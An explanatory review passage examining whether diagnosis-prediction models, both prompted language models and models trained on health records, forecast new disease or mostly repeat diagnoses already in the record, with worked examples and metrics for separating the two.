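# Do language models that predict diagnoses infer new disease or repeat the record?

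## The prediction task, and what counts as repetition or shallow association

Diagnosis prediction means forecasting, from a patient's medical history, which diseases doctors will record next. Researchers have trained neural networks to do this for about a decade, and in the past few years they have also tried large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The models use electronic health records, which contain a patient's dated diagnoses, treatments, test results and notes. According to *ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), more than 99% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal government had a certified record system in 2024, as did 91% of doctors in office practice.

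Many of the diagnoses doctors will write down at a patient's next visit are already in the record. A patient who has diabetes today, for example, will almost certainly still have it next spring. A model can therefore get many answers right by repeating old ones, so a good score alone doesn't show whether it inferred anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *EviCare* that language models working alone tend to rely on "shallow textual associations or the repetition of previously seen diagnoses". That claim, which is the one tested here, needs clarifying because repetition is often correct and there is no standard way to measure how shallow an association is.

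### Records, codes and categories

A hospital record mixes several kinds of data. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) lists bedside measurements such as heart rate, laboratory results, drugs, procedures such as dialysis, free-text notes, scan reports, and billing codes.

The diagnoses that models try to predict usually come from billing codes, which are standard labels from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how trained coders at one Boston hospital read the signed notes from a stay and assign up to 39 diagnoses. Coders typically do this after the patient has gone home, and the codes carry no time of diagnosis, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*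 warns. Because some conditions are never coded and others are coded wrongly, the "right answer" a model tries to predict is the billed diagnosis, which approximates what the patient had.

The current American version of the ICD has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, far too many to predict one by one from a few thousand patients. Researchers usually predict the broader groups defined in the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains. The latest version, *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses*, sorts the codes into over 530 categories and, unlike the original, can put a code in more than one. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, for instance, "essential hypertension" and "hypertensive heart disease" both belong to "hypertension".

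Whether a diagnosis counts as a repeat depends on the unit used. If a patient with essential hypertension on record is diagnosed with hypertensive heart disease at the next visit, the diagnosis has a new ICD code but falls in a CCS category already in the record. Category counts also vary between papers for reasons largely unrelated to disease. Zhang and colleagues report 842 "CCS codes" for one dataset, well above the 530 or so diagnosis categories. Their appendix mentions mapping procedure codes as well, which probably explains the surplus. If so, some of the "diagnoses" in their benchmark are procedures.

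Much of the research uses two public datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults and 49,785 admissions involving critical care between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-IV covers patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, according to PhysioNet, the site that distributes it. *M3*, a paper on querying the data in plain language, reports that MIMIC-IV includes about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations.

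A "visit" in these datasets generally means a hospital stay, and most people have few. After Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone with only one visit, MIMIC-III had 5,449 patients, with an average of 2.6 visits each. For many of these patients, the whole history is a single earlier stay. MIMIC-IV had 79,393 patients after the same exclusion, with an average of 4.15 visits each. In both datasets, a visit has 11 or 12 categories on average.

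### Predicting the next visit

The standard task is next-visit prediction. The model receives a patient's visits so far, $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_t$, each with its set of diagnosis codes (and sometimes notes, drugs and test results), and predicts the set of codes for visit $t+1$. A diagnosis actually recorded at visit $t+1$ is *recurring* if it appeared in any earlier visit and *new* if it didn't. Some papers, including *Risk Horizons* (2026), use "repeated" and "novel" instead.

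An invented patient is admitted to hospital with pneumonia in March, and the coders also record her hypertension and diabetes. In September she returns with heart failure, and they record hypertension and diabetes again. A model is given the records of those two stays and has to predict the diagnoses for her third, in January. The correct diagnoses are hypertension, diabetes, heart failure and acute kidney failure. The first three are recurring diagnoses from earlier stays, and the kidney failure is new.

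Some studies predict only selected diseases instead of the whole list. Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2023), in *CPLLM*, make a yes-or-no prediction about one disease, such as chronic kidney disease, and leave out patients who had it at their first visit. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, forecast the first onset of seven conditions two or five years ahead. They exclude any case whose history already contains a code for the condition, along with any onset in the first year after the forecast. With these exclusions, the target disease is never in the model's input, so a model gains nothing by trying to copy it.

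### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the model's top five guesses for January are hypertension, diabetes, heart failure, pneumonia and anemia. Three are right.

- **Precision@k** is the share of the top *k* guesses that are right. Here precision@5 is 3/5, or 0.6.
- **Recall@k** is the share of the true diagnoses that the top *k* guesses include. Here recall@5 is 3/4, or 0.75.

All three hits are copies from the record, and the one new diagnosis is missing. Neither number gives any hint of that.

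The formulas also differ between papers, so comparing scores across them is risky. Zhang and colleagues divide the hits by *k* or by the number of true codes, whichever is smaller. On their formula the same five guesses get a "precision" of 0.75, because there are only four true codes and dividing by that number gives recall. Their "accuracy@k" is also a form of recall, the total hits over all patients divided by the total number of true codes. Language models write out a list and don't usually attach a probability to each item, so Meng and colleagues take the first *k* different labels in the order the model wrote them.

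To evaluate predictions of a single disease, researchers tend to use **AUROC**, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has (or will get) the disease above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Gao and colleagues' own model scored 0.857 for congestive heart failure within two years, so it would order about 86 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The share of flagged patients who develop heart failure can be different from 86%. When a disease is rare, that share may be less than half.

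### When repeating is right

In the example, copying produced three hits and one miss. The miss was pneumonia, because most people get over the infection in weeks. Hypertension, by contrast, normally counts as chronic under the definition in AHRQ's *Central Distributor SEDD*, which requires a condition to last at least 12 months and meet a further test, such as a need for continuing treatment.

The billing rules also treat chronic and resolved conditions differently. Under CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the American coding rules now in force, an outpatient clinic may code a chronic disease every time it treats the patient for it, but should not code a condition that was treated and no longer exists. For hospital stays, the rule excludes diagnoses from an earlier episode that have no bearing on the current stay. That definition dates from 1985, so it also applied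 to the MIMIC admissions. Carrying hypertension forward is a sound forecast, but carrying last winter's pneumonia forward with the same confidence fails to account for pneumonia being an acute disease. Zhang and colleagues describe a language model that predicted a bleeding and clotting disorder simply because it appeared in earlier visits, though the condition is typically acute.

Diagnoses are classed as new or recurring based on the record, which may not match the course of the patient's disease. If someone gets pneumonia twice, a model that copies the earlier code is counted as correct, even though the second infection is unrelated to the first. Hypertension can also count as new in January because a coder left it out the previous March.

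Whether copying is a fault also depends on the task. A model may be asked to forecast a future visit, or to diagnose an illness the patient has now from symptoms, examination and tests. In the second task, an old diagnosis is background that may explain today's breathlessness or distract from the real cause.

A third task is assigning billing codes to a finished note, which mostly requires copying. Coders should ordinarily code a diagnosis that the doctor has put in the discharge summary. They may not turn an abnormal blood result into a diagnosis unless the doctor has indicated that it matters, so a coding model that inferred diseases for itself would break the rules. Coders still need some judgment, because doctors sometimes carry resolved conditions over into the summary, and under CDC's guidelines coders should not report those. They must also consider the setting, since "probable pneumonia"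 gets the pneumonia code at discharge from a hospital but not in an outpatient clinic. High scores on coding finished notes are therefore no evidence that a model can forecast or diagnose.

### Repetition, shallow association and leaked answers

A model can reach a correct diagnosis without clinical inference in at least three ways, which discussions often conflate.

*Repetition* means that the model predicts a diagnosis already recorded in the patient's earlier visits. Anyone with the record can check for it by comparing the predicted diagnoses with the earlier ones.

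A *shallow association* is a link between words or codes that often occur together, which the model uses in place of the clinical facts that would justify the diagnosis. The predicted diagnosis may never have appeared in the patient's record. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the language model Qwen3-8B predicted pulmonary heart disease for a patient with a history of heart failure. The two conditions often appear together in medical writing, but this patient's record had no evidence of pulmonary hypertension, the raised pressure in the lung arteries that would have linked them.

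Shallow association is harder to define than repetition, because good doctors use associations too. So does EviCare, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose. It counts how many patients have had each pair of diagnoses and gives the strongest pairs to the language model as evidence. One such pair links "cardiac dysrhythmias" to "conduction disorders". Co-occurrence alone therefore doesn't make an association shallow. A more usable test is to edit the input. If the prediction stays the same when the clinical facts change, or changes when only the wording does, the model was probably relying on the wording.

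*Answer leakage* is a flaw in the test in which the input includes the diagnosis to be predicted, or something that reveals it, before that information would exist in real use. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of sepsis, where an input showing that doctors have started antibiotics also reveals what they suspected. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more direct form in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Of the published models that predict outcomes during a hospital stay, 40.2% used ICD codes from that same stay, which coders finalize only after discharge. Their own models predicted death in hospital very accurately from such codes, and the most important codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care".

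Repeating an old code is not leakage in this sense, because the invented patient's September diagnoses are already on file when she arrives in January and a model can fairly use them. It would be leakage to give the model her January discharge summary and ask it to predict her January diagnoses.

### Prompted and record-trained models

Two different kinds of system predict diagnoses. In *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 84 models for health records, of which 50 work on clinical or biomedical text and 34 work on the timeline of events in a patient's history.

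In experiments on diagnosis prediction, the model that works from text is usually a *prompted language model*. Researchers write the patient's history out in words and ask the model for the likely diagnoses, without training it on the hospital's records. A *record-trained model* has learned from thousands or millions of coded histories and scores every code in a fixed list. Gao and colleagues trained one on records from about 900,000 patients of one New York health system. It scored 0.857 on the heart failure task, compared with 0.736 for MedGemma-27B, a medical language model that they only prompted. Ben Shoham and Rappoport made a hybrid by taking Llama 2, a general language model, and training it further on patients' diagnoses written out as text.

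Both kinds of model can repeat earlier diagnoses, possibly for different reasons. Gao and colleagues point out that a model trained on records lowers its training error by predicting a chronic condition again once it has appeared. Zhang and colleagues attribute repetition in language models to training on next-word prediction, which they think favors whatever is familiar from the context. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment that isolates the effect of this training.

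### Shortcut learning, and what the claim asserts

Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut learning" when a model scores well by the wrong method. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) credit the term to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues and illustrate it with a model that has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The model can answer "yes" because both questions contain "can", "to" and a question mark, and it will be right on many pairs.

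Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built such a shortcut into restaurant and shop reviews. They inserted the word "honestly" into no one-star reviews, a quarter of two-star reviews, and so on up to all five-star reviews. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the rating. On test reviews with the same pattern, it was right 63.4% of the time. When they reversed the pattern, so that "honestly" appeared more often in bad reviews, accuracy fell to 36.4%. Larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, were not reliably immune to the shortcuts in their tests.

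Old diagnoses are an unusual shortcut because they can be medically relevant. Hypertension last year is an excellent medical reason to expect hypertension this year, whereas the word "honestly" in a restaurant review has nothing to do with the restaurant's quality. Repeating an old diagnosis becomes a shortcut when the disease has passed, or when someone takes the resulting score as proof that the model can detect illnesses nobody has recorded yet.

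*EviCare* therefore claims that prompted models mostly output diagnoses already in the record, that most of their correct answers are of this kind, and that they rely on surface links between words when they predict something new. The first two claims can be checked by counting, but the third needs experiments on the input. All three are about prompted models in general, yet the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on their own were LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both small by current standards. Their main evidence is a poor score on new diagnoses, which has more than one possible explanation. For example, the invented patient's records from March and September may have contained no sign of the kidney failure in January that any model could have found.

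## Why repeating the record scores well

Repeating the record scores well mainly because patients keep their diseases. In the MIMIC data, at least half of the diagnoses at a typical later visit seem to be in the patient's record already. At another health system, a list of old diagnoses beat some trained models. Researchers have measured these properties of the data, but there is much less evidence about why language models in particular repeat the record.

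### How much of a visit is old

Zhang and colleagues report that an average MIMIC-III visit has 12.08 CCS categories, 6.15 of them new to the patient. In MIMIC-IV the figures are 11.30 and 4.82. Taken at face value, these averages mean that 49% of the categories in a MIMIC-III visit and 57% in a MIMIC-IV visit repeat ones already in the patient's record.

These shares could understate repetition at later visits, because everything at a patient's first visit is new, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their averages include first visits. If they do, and if first visits have as many categories as the average visit, the 5,449 first visits in MIMIC-III account for about 65,800 of the roughly 87,000 new categories. That leaves about 21,100 for the 8,692 later visits, or 2.4 each, so 80% of the categories at a later visit would be repeats. The same calculation gives 76% for MIMIC-IV.

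The scores in the paper fit the lower figures better. Most later visits in MIMIC-III are second visits, so the history is a single stay with about 12 categories. If 80% of the next visit's categories repeated from that stay, listing the old categories would find most of the correct ones in fewer than 20 guesses. Yet Qwen3-8B, which according to Zhang and colleagues mostly repeats, found only 46% of the true categories with 20 guesses, and their best system found 52%. The repeated share in MIMIC-III is therefore probably about half, though only a recount of the data would settle it.

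Chronic disease is the obvious reason for the overlap. *Context-aware Health Event Prediction via Transition Functions on Dynamic Disease Graphs* (Lu, Han and Ning, 2021) splits each visit's diagnoses into "persistent" ones, which were also recorded at the previous visit, and "emerging" ones, which weren't. This is a narrower idea of repetition than the one used here. If the invented patient from the previous section had pneumonia at her March and January visits but not at the September visit between them, the January pneumonia would count as emerging even though it was already in her record.

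Some new codes also record old disease. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), 48% of the people who got their first diabetes code in the year after joining a study already had blood sugar in the diabetic range when they joined, compared with 13% of those who got the code two to five years after joining. Blood sugar was measured by HbA1c, which reflects the average over the past few months. The date of a first code depends partly on when somebody notices the disease. A model has little chance of predicting that date from past codes alone, but it might if it also receives the blood test result.

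### Copy rules as competitors

The simplest way to measure how well repetition predicts diagnoses is to score a rule that only copies past codes. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) did this in *Doctor AI*, using the records of 263,706 primary care patients at Sutter Health in California. They trained recurrent neural networks, which process a history one visit at a time, to predict which of 1,183 broad ICD-9 diagnosis codes would appear at the next visit. They compared the networks with two copy rules. One predicts the codes from the patient's last visit, and the other predicts the most frequent codes in the patient's history.

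| Method | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from the last visit | 29.17 | 29.17 | 29.17 |
| Patient's most frequent past codes | 56.63 | 67.39 | 71.68 |
| Logistic regression | 43.24 | 54.04 | 60.76 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 46.66 | 57.38 | 64.03 |
| Best recurrent network | 64.30 | 74.31 | 79.58 |

With ten guesses, the frequency rule reached 88% of the best network's recall without any training. It also beat logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) by about 10 points or more, but that comparison is unfair to the two trained models. Choi and colleagues gave them at most the last five visits, while the frequency rule could use the entire history, which averaged almost 55 visits for these patients. The recurrent network also had the whole history, so its lead of about 8 points over the rule is the better estimate of what learning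 added.

Some features of the dataset favor copying. An average visit had only about three codes, counting drugs and procedures, so ten guesses leave room for a patient's regular diagnoses. The last-visit rule does badly for the same reason, since it usually produces only a few codes. Choi and colleagues also took codes from problem lists, which are doctors' running lists of a patient's conditions, and from a study of heart failure, a chronic disease. A copy rule would probably do worse on patients who see a doctor once every few years.

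The best network's recall also rose as histories got longer, in a test on 5,800 patients with more than 100 visits each. Choi and colleagues suggest that the network estimates a patient's condition better from a longer record, or that very sick people are easier to predict. A longer history may also simply contain more of the codes that will come up next. We can't tell which explanation is right from their overall recall figures, because they don't separate recurring from new diagnoses.

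A much newer model scored worse than a copy rule on one measure. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients at Mass General Brigham. A day into each patient's stay, the model generates 50 possible continuations of the record, and its predicted probability of a diagnosis is the share that contain it. The researchers compared the model with a copy rule based only on whether the disease is already documented, either on the problem list or from an earlier admission. The rule's prediction is the share of patients with the same status in the training data who got that diagnosis.

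Over 116 groups of diagnoses, the rule had an average AUROC of 0.742 and the model 0.717. When a score can take only two values, AUROC equals one half plus half the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

A value of 0.742 therefore means that, for the average disease, prior documentation was 48 percentage points more common among patients who received the diagnosis at discharge than among those who didn't. For diagnoses that weren't yet documented, the rule can't distinguish between patients, while the model scored 0.693.

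The transformer may not have received each patient's full history, so this result doesn't show that it was worse than the rule at using that history. Lyu and colleagues put the problem list at the start of each record but gave the model only the most recent 2,048 tokens (units of data). An average training record had almost 10,000, so after a day of intensive care the old diagnoses may often have been cut off. The rule could also use diagnoses from earlier admissions that weren't on the problem list. The transformer scored higher than the rule on the area under the precision-recall curve, 0.174 to 0.141, a measure that gives more weight to whether the highest-ranked patients have the disease.

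### The best list is mostly old diagnoses

A model would put old diagnoses first even if it predicted perfectly calibrated probabilities. Let $p_c$ be the chance that diagnosis $c$ appears at the next visit, given everything in the record. If a model submits a list $S$ of $k$ diagnoses, the expected number of correct ones is

$$E[\text{hits}] = \sum_{c \in S} p_c .$$

The sum is largest when $S$ contains the $k$ diagnoses with the highest $p_c$. This holds even when diseases tend to occur together, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. Precision@k divides the hits by a fixed $k$, so the same list maximizes it. Recall divides by the number of true diagnoses, which varies, so the best list for recall can differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues state the same principle as a lemma to justify taking a trained network's top-ranked diagnoses as candidates.

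Their MIMIC-III counts give a rough idea of how much more likely a given old diagnosis is to appear at the next visit than a given new one. If a patient has one earlier stay with 12 categories on record, and about six of the next visit's 12 categories are repeats, each old category has about a 50% chance of coming back. The other six come from the 273 categories the patient hasn't had, so each of those has about a 2% chance. Real probabilities vary enormously around these averages, but a model needs strong evidence to rank a new diagnosis above a typical old one.

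Suppose the invented patient has an 80% chance of another hypertension code in January and a 20% chance of acute kidney failure. A 20% chance of kidney failure would be a serious warning, but a model that replaced hypertension with kidney failure on a full list would lose 0.6 expected hits. The patient's doctor already knows about the hypertension and would presumably find the kidney failure warning more useful, but precision and recall count each as one diagnosis.

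New diagnoses can make up half of those recorded at a visit and still rarely reach the top of a model's list. It is often nearly certain that some new diagnosis will appear, but the probability is divided among so many candidates that each one is unlikely. New diagnoses may rank just below the cutoff, so a list full of old ones doesn't prove that the model can't assess new ones.

### Copy-forwarding

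Doctors and billing staff also enter the same diagnosis at visit after visit, a practice called copy-forwarding. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) studied this practice in *Context Clues*, using records from an academic medical center. The average patient had 1,364 events but only 237 different ones, so each distinct event appeared almost six times on average.

The repetition rate of a patient record is the share of its n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive events, that occur more than once in it. A 1-gram is a single event, such as a hypertension code, and a 3-gram is three events in a row. In one comparison, half a million patient records were much more repetitive than a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, especially for runs of three and four events.

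The measure covers much more than copied diagnoses, however, because the records also contain drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. A hospital that orders the same blood tests every morning will produce the same run of events each day. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated test in intensive care is probably more informative than another hypertension code, and that their rate treats the two alike.

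They then sorted patients into four equal groups by how repetitive their records were and compared prediction errors on 14 yes-or-no tasks, such as readmission within 30 days, an abnormal blood test or a first diagnosis of lupus. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Their best model, a Mamba network with a context of about 16,000 tokens, scored 0.0605 for the quarter of patients with the least repetitive records and 0.0746 for the quarter with the most repetitive, a 23% higher error.

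This is compatible with the idea that repetition makes prediction easy, because copying can't help on these tasks the way it helps with next-visit lists. For the diagnosis tasks, the benchmark leaves out patients who already have the disease, and the other tasks don't involve predicting old diagnoses. Repeating old codes can raise a model's score when those codes are among the right answers, but otherwise it may have no effect or even lower the score.

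Sicker patients could also account for some or all of the difference. People with repetitive records have often spent a lot of time in hospitals, and they are more likely to be readmitted or have abnormal tests. A higher event rate raises the Brier score even if the model is just as good. Someone who always predicts the true event rate $\pi$ gets a score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.061 when 6.5% of patients have the event and 0.074 when 8.1% do. That small change in the event rate would produce nearly the whole gap. A fairer comparison would use the Brier skill score, which Gao and colleagues report for their own model:

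$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

It is zero for a model that does no better than predicting the event rate for everyone, and positive for one that does.

Wornow, Bedi and colleagues hypothesized that repeated events might crowd useful information out of a model's limited input. If so, a longer input should help most when records are repetitive. Increasing the input from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens lowered Mamba's Brier score by 0.0039 for the least repetitive quarter of records and by 0.0044 for the most repetitive. These gains are almost the same, so crowding out is at most a small part of the explanation.

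### What training adds

The data alone would push almost any trained predictor toward repetition. For models trained on records, there is also direct evidence that the training objective matters, because Gao and colleagues changed it. Their model's training normally gives equal weight to predicting a condition the first time and the tenth time. They added a factor $\lambda$ that reduces this weight for each time the correct answer has already appeared in the patient's history, down to a minimum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a diagnosis that has appeared three times before counts for an eighth as much as a new one.

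A strong version of this penalty ($\lambda = 0.25$) nearly doubled the share of heart attack patients whom the model flagged by the time of their first recorded heart attack. Precision and recall over all events, old and new, tended to fall. So the usual objective rewards repetition at the expense of early warnings. The size of the effect is less clear, because the share of patients flagged in time depends on where the researchers set the alarm threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and with the milder penalty, its average across seven diseases for first diagnoses within two years rose only from 0.772 to 0.780.

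Prompted language models, by contrast, were trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text, not the next hospital visit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to this objective, but their comparison of language models with record-trained networks can't test that explanation, because the two also differ in training data and output format.

Gao and colleagues come closer, although they were asking another question. They trained two models on the same hospital records with the same vocabulary, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the whole next visit. For first diagnoses within two years, the next-token model had an average AUROC of 0.642, far below the 0.772 for the version of the next-visit model that had no penalty on repeats. This is some evidence that next-token training is a poor way to forecast new disease. But the researchers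 also had to extract the predictions differently, by simulating 64 futures with the next-token model and querying the next-visit model directly. Running up to 256 simulations didn't close the gap. The researchers didn't count how often each model repeated old diagnoses in this comparison, and neither model was trained on ordinary prose.

Circuits called induction heads are a plausible mechanism for copying in language models. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have described these circuits in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes whatever followed it then more likely to come next. If the invented patient's record lists "hypertension, diabetes" in March and again in September, an induction head would make "diabetes" more likely once the model had written "hypertension"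 for January.

Copying earlier diagnoses would be useful for diabetes but could be harmful for pneumonia, because the circuit responds to word order and doesn't need information about how long a disease lasts. Zhang and colleagues didn't look for induction heads in the models they tested, so the idea that these circuits cause the repeated diagnoses is a guess. A language model could also repeat old diagnoses for the same good reason as a doctor, having learned from medical text that diabetes is usually permanent. Or it may rely on the history because it has no statistics on what a particular hospital's coders tend to record. Any of these causes would produce much the same list for a patient with only chronic diseases.

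### Word probabilities are not disease probabilities

The argument for putting old diagnoses at the top of the ranking depends on the model ranking diseases by $p_c$, the probability that each disease is recorded. But a language model computes the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. These probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for "hypertension" as the next diagnosis in the list leaves less for "diabetes". The values of $p_c$ don't have this constraint, because a patient can have both diseases. They add up to the expected number of diagnoses at the visit, which is about 12 in MIMIC-III.

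Wording also affects the probability a model assigns to a diagnosis. "Heart failure", "congestive heart failure" and "CHF" can split the probability of what counts here as one disease. Once the model has written "hypertension", it is unlikely to write it again as the next item, though the patient is as likely to have hypertension as before. A phrase may also be probable because it is common in medical writing or appeared a few lines earlier, even if the patient is unlikely to have the disease.

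Gao, Myers and colleagues tested how far apart the two kinds of probability can be in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025). They studied 660 hospital patients whose charts physicians had reviewed for sepsis, arrhythmia and congestive heart failure. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into text and asked two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had each condition. Each model could answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the researchers computed the probability of disease from the probabilities of those two answers.

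The average AUROC was 0.499, the same as guessing. All the probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. Asking the models to state a percentage in words worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.509. For heart failure, Llama's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.77, meaning they were off by about 77 percentage points on average.

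Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The input also left out the patients' earlier diagnoses, so the experiment didn't directly test copying. It does show that the probability a model assigns to a word can be useless as an estimate of disease risk even when its internal representations contain relevant information. Gao, Myers and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the models' representations of the same patients, and its AUROC for sepsis nearly matched that of a classifier trained on the raw measurements.

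## How to measure repetition

To measure how much of a model's score comes from repetition, we have to compare its predictions with both the next visit and the record so far. The clearest measures come from research on grocery shopping, where people also tend to buy the same things again, and they work for diagnoses too. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, split each shopper's next basket into items the shopper had bought before and new items, and scored the two parts separately.

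### The measures and a worked example

For one patient, let $H$ be the set of all diagnoses from earlier visits, $T$ the set of true diagnoses at the next visit, and $P$ the model's list of predictions. For any sets $A$ and $B$, $|A|$ is the number of items in $A$, $A \cap B$ is the set of items in both, and $A \setminus B$ is the set of items in $A$ but not in $B$.

The repetition share is the fraction of a list that was already in the record. It can describe the predictions or the truth:

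$$r(P) = \frac{|P \cap H|}{|P|}, \qquad r(T) = \frac{|T \cap H|}{|T|}$$

Excess repetition is the difference between them, $r(P) - r(T)$. The number of wrongly repeated diagnoses is $|(P \cap H) \setminus T|$, the old diagnoses that the model predicted and that didn't come back. Recall on new diagnoses is the share of the truly new ones that the model found:

$$\text{new recall} = \frac{|P \cap (T \setminus H)|}{|T \setminus H|}$$

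Suppose the invented patient from the earlier sections has a history of hypertension, diabetes, heart failure, pneumonia and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). At her next visit, the coders record hypertension, diabetes, heart failure, acute kidney injury (the newer name for acute kidney failure) and anemia. Model A predicts the five diagnoses already in her history. Model B predicts hypertension, heart failure, acute kidney injury, chronic lung disease and a urinary infection.

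| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Repetition share (0.6 in the truth) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Excess repetition | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Wrongly repeated diagnoses | 2 | 0 |
| Recall on recurring diagnoses | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Recall on new diagnoses | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| New guesses that were right | none made | 1/3 |

Both models have a precision of 0.6, but they reach it differently. Precision is an average of a model's accuracy on its old guesses and on its new ones, weighted by the repetition share:

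$$\text{precision} = r(P) \times (\text{share of old guesses right}) + (1 - r(P)) \times (\text{share of new guesses right})$$

This is $1.0 \times 0.6 + 0 = 0.6$ for model A and $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$ for model B.

Excess repetition is not a fault in itself, because even a forecaster with perfect probabilities would fill the list mostly with old diagnoses, as the previous section explained. The same happens in shopping predictions. In one retailer's data, Li and colleagues found that 41% of the items in the true baskets were repeats, but the methods that favored repeats filled nearly every place with old items. The harm from repetition lies in the diagnoses that the model wrongly repeats and the new ones that it misses.

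A repeat counted as wrong may not be the model's mistake. Model A's prediction of pneumonia is a real error, but atrial fibrillation often lasts, and the coders may have left it out this time. It therefore helps to count wrong repeats separately for acute and chronic diseases.

New recall can also be misleading on its own, because a model can raise it by guessing many common diseases. The table therefore includes the share of new guesses that were right. Model B correctly predicted one new diagnosis but also gave two false alarms.

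### Details that change the numbers

The repetition share depends on the length of the predicted list. A patient with 12 old categories can have at most 12 repeats, so the share for a 20-item list can't exceed 60%. When Li and colleagues lengthened the predicted baskets from 10 to 20 items, methods that tended to repeat old items included a larger share of new ones, apparently only because they had run out of old ones. Comparisons between models should use the same $k$ and report the highest possible share, which for each patient is $\min(k, |H|)/k$.

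The method of averaging also affects the score. Li and colleagues compute new recall for each shopper and average over those who bought at least one new item. The equivalent for hospital data leaves out patients with no new diagnoses, so false alarms about them don't lower the score. Another option is to pool all patients' new diagnoses before computing recall. If a model finds one patient's only new diagnosis and none of another patient's nine, the average recall is 0.5 but the pooled recall is 0.1.

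Lu and colleagues instead divide both the hits on old diagnoses and the hits on new ones by the total number of true diagnoses, so the two scores add up to overall recall. With this formula, model B's score on new diagnoses is 1/5 instead of 1/2, and even a perfect model would score only 2/5. A low score may therefore just mean that few of the true diagnoses were new.

The true repetition share has to be calculated from the same patients as the predictions. This can be done for the intensive care patients of Lyu and colleagues, who scored 116 common groups of diagnoses. These groups accounted for 34,279 recorded diagnoses in the test data. Of these, 16,251 hadn't been documented before, and the other 53% or so were repeats. That is close to the previous section's rough estimate of one half for MIMIC-III. In the three shopping datasets, the share ranged from 19% to 60%.

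Finally, researchers should score a copy rule the same way they score the models. Without one, they can miss that a model does worse than copying. Three of the five neural networks for predicting purchases that Li and colleagues tested had originally been compared only with a list of the most popular products, the same for every shopper. On grocery orders from Instacart, a rule that predicted each shopper's own most frequent purchases had a recall@10 of 0.326, while four of the five networks scored between 0.071 and 0.213.

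A pure copy rule leaves places in the list empty when the history is short. Li and colleagues fill the remaining places with the most popular items overall. The medical equivalent would list the patient's own most frequent diagnoses and then the hospital's most common ones. This rule is also a useful baseline for new diagnoses, since it finds some of them without using anything about the patient except which diagnoses to skip.

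### Three ways to score new diagnoses

Papers that report a score for "new diagnoses" may have computed it in different ways. To see how much this matters, suppose that models A and B score every disease, so each list of five is the top of a longer ranking. Model A ranks anemia sixth and kidney injury eighth. Model B ranks kidney injury third, as before, and anemia far below tenth.

| Scoring method, with five guesses | Model A | Model B |
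|---|---|---|
| Score the full list against the new diagnoses | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| Remove old diagnoses, then take the top five | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Foresight's filter, new diagnoses | 2/2 | 1/2 or 2/2 |
| Foresight's filter, recurring diagnoses | 3/3 | 3/3 |

**Scoring the full list** keeps old diagnoses in the model's ranking but counts only hits on new ones. The old diagnoses take up places, so model A scores zero even though it ranked both new diseases just below the cutoff. This is a fair measure of what a doctor would see on a single list, but a poor measure of whether the model can tell which new diseases are likely.

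In their new-diagnosis test, Zhang and colleagues count a predicted code as a hit only if it is among the true codes and absent from all earlier visits. Their precision formula can divide by the number of true codes, but it is somewhat unclear whether that number includes all true codes or only the new ones. Model B scores 1/5 if all are counted and 1/2 if only the new ones are.

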